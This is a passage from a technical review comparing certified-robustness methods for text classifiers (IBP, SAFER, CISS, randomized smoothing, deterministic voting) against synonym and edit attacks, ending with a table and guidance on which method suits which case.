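The comparison's set-up is reasonably fair. All methods faced the same kind of attacker, the first three rows use word-level convolutional networks, and the IBP networks trained for 60 passes through IMDB, compared with 10 for SAFER. The method of Jia and colleagues also did better here than in their own paper, where it certified 74.2%, so Ye and colleagues did not handicap it.

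SAFER's lead over IBP on IMDB is weak evidence. The 1.42-point difference is about 18 of 1,250 reviews, and each method's score has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of reviews. The lead also depends on K, which limits the size of SAFER's perturbation sets. Of the five values tested, only K = 100 clearly beat IBP.

SAFER's 11-point lead on Amazon, across 6,500 reviews, is far too large to be chance, but none of the methods did well. There are five possible ratings, so always predicting the most common one would give a certified accuracy of at least 20%. Both IBP networks scored below 20%, and SAFER scored less than five points above it.

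On IMDB, SAFER with BERT leads IBP with a convolutional network by 7.6 points. Replacing the convolutional network with BERT accounts for 6.2 of those points, and replacing IBP with smoothing accounts for the other 1.4. Zhang and colleagues measured 82.8% for SAFER with BERT, which would reduce the lead to about three points. Still, being able to use BERT at all is a real advantage of smoothing.

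Clean accuracy may matter more than any of these gaps, particularly if attacks are rare, because it affects ordinary use. On IMDB, SAFER's convolutional network had 88.09% clean accuracy, about seven points more than the 81% of the IBP-trained one in the paper by Jia and colleagues.

The choice of synonym table could change the ranking. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight close neighbours for each word, and a language model then removes replacements that don't fit the sentence. When they linked all neighbours of neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". With this table, many words would share a group far too large for SAFER's perturbation sets, and the overlaps would be smaller. IBP needs only each word's own neighbours, so it might do better there. Neither paper reports SAFER's results on this table.

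A later comparison favours smoothing more strongly. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) introduced CISS and reports its certified accuracy as 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. It gives no result for IBP with BERT because the intervals became too loose to use. It also reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased.

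Those results don't fit well with the earlier ones. CISS reportedly beats the next-best method on IMDB by 7.2%, which puts that method at roughly 70%, far below the 87.35% and 79.74% in *SAFER*. Zhang and colleagues measured about 84% for CISS on IMDB. Test set-ups evidently differ as much as methods do, so rankings are only trustworthy within one table.

In their overview, Zhang and colleagues rate the accuracy of deterministic methods on large datasets as "low", which seems too harsh for the small networks in *SAFER*. They also say these methods cover insertion, deletion and reordering as well as substitution. That is probably too generous, since Jia and colleagues list insertions and deletions as future work.

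### A vote without sampling

A vote that involves no randomness can also provide a certificate. Suppose we split the words of a text into ten groups by position, so that the first group gets words 1, 11, 21 and so on. The base classifier labels each group separately, and the most common label wins. Each word belongs to one group, so replacing it can change only one vote. If nine groups vote "spam" and one votes "legitimate", the label stays the same after any three replacements because at least six votes for "spam" remain, but four replacements could produce a tie.

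Voting over ten separate groups of words takes ten runs instead of thousands, and the result is certain, but it certifies fewer replaced words. A unanimous vote of ten groups certifies four replaced words, compared with six for random masking that also shows a tenth of the text. With 20 groups, the maximum is nine, compared with 13 for random masking that shows a twentieth. The maximum is lower because an attacker can affect a different group with each replaced word, whereas random copies often contain two of the replaced words, or none.

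If words are grouped by position, an insertion shifts the later words into other groups. Assigning each word to a group by a fixed rule based on its spelling prevents this. An inserted or deleted word then affects only one group, but a replacement can affect two, the old word's and the new word's. With ten groups, a unanimous vote would hold against up to four insertions or deletions, but only two replacements.

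The base classifier must classify the text from a small part of it in both schemes. Fixed groups are therefore most promising for long texts with many clues, such as spam emails. They would probably have the same problems as heavy masking on short film reviews.

### Which method suits which case

The main methods differ most in what they need from the model:

| Method | Access to the model | Models tested | Edits covered | Work per certificate |
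|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | weights and special training | small networks | listed replacements | about two passes |
| Linear bounds | weights | transformers of up to six layers | small changes to one word's vector | seconds to many minutes |
| LipsLev | weights and special training | one convolutional layer | any character edits | one pass |
| Exhaustive check | queries only | any | short lists of edits | one run per permitted text |
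| Random smoothing | queries, ideally also training | any, including large language models | synonyms, any replacements or any word edits | thousands of runs |

Deterministic bounds are much faster to run than random smoothing. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, while CERT-ED needs 3.3 seconds for one, although with a much larger model on different hardware. After certification, an IBP-trained network still needs only one run per answer because the certificate applies to the network itself, while a smoothed classifier needs perhaps 100 because its certificate applies only to the vote across runs. IBP does slow down training, making each pass through the data take two to four times as long.

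*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tries to reduce the computation smoothing requires by using a faster proxy to decide which inputs to approve as robust. The proxy sometimes approves an input wrongly, and the guarantee limits this risk on average over inputs, not for each one. The paper sensibly reports the risk for each class in image datasets, because an average can hide one class with many wrong approvals.

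The difference between certainty and a 95% or 99.9% confidence level usually matters less than it seems. Smoothing can reach a higher confidence level with little extra sampling, as explained in the section on sampling. A deterministic proof can also fail in practice because of rounding errors or a bug. Certainty matters more when a dispute may depend on a single certificate, or when an attacker can request certificates repeatedly.

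The choice then follows from the attacker and the model:

- If the permitted variants number a few thousand or fewer, check them all. Short sentences with few synonyms and few replacements are the typical case.
- If the attacker can replace every word with a synonym and a small network is accurate enough, use IBP. It is the better choice for a busy service that must answer each request in one run.
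- If the same task needs BERT or a larger model, use SAFER. The accuracy gained from the model is likely to exceed any difference between the two kinds of proof.
- If the attacker can use words outside any list, use random masking for replacements and random deletion when insertions are possible. IBP has no practical answer to either.
- If the model is available only through queries, smoothing is the only general option. Anyone who can't train the model on altered copies should expect smaller radii.
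- If single-character edits are the only threat, an exhaustive check gives the best certificate for a small network, and CERT-ED probably does for a large one. LipsLev makes sense when a certificate has to arrive within milliseconds and low accuracy is acceptable.

Linear bounds for transformers are not yet a practical alternative to smoothing for word edits. They are more useful for studying how a particular network responds to small changes in its word vectors, which smoothing can't show because it doesn't use the network's internals.
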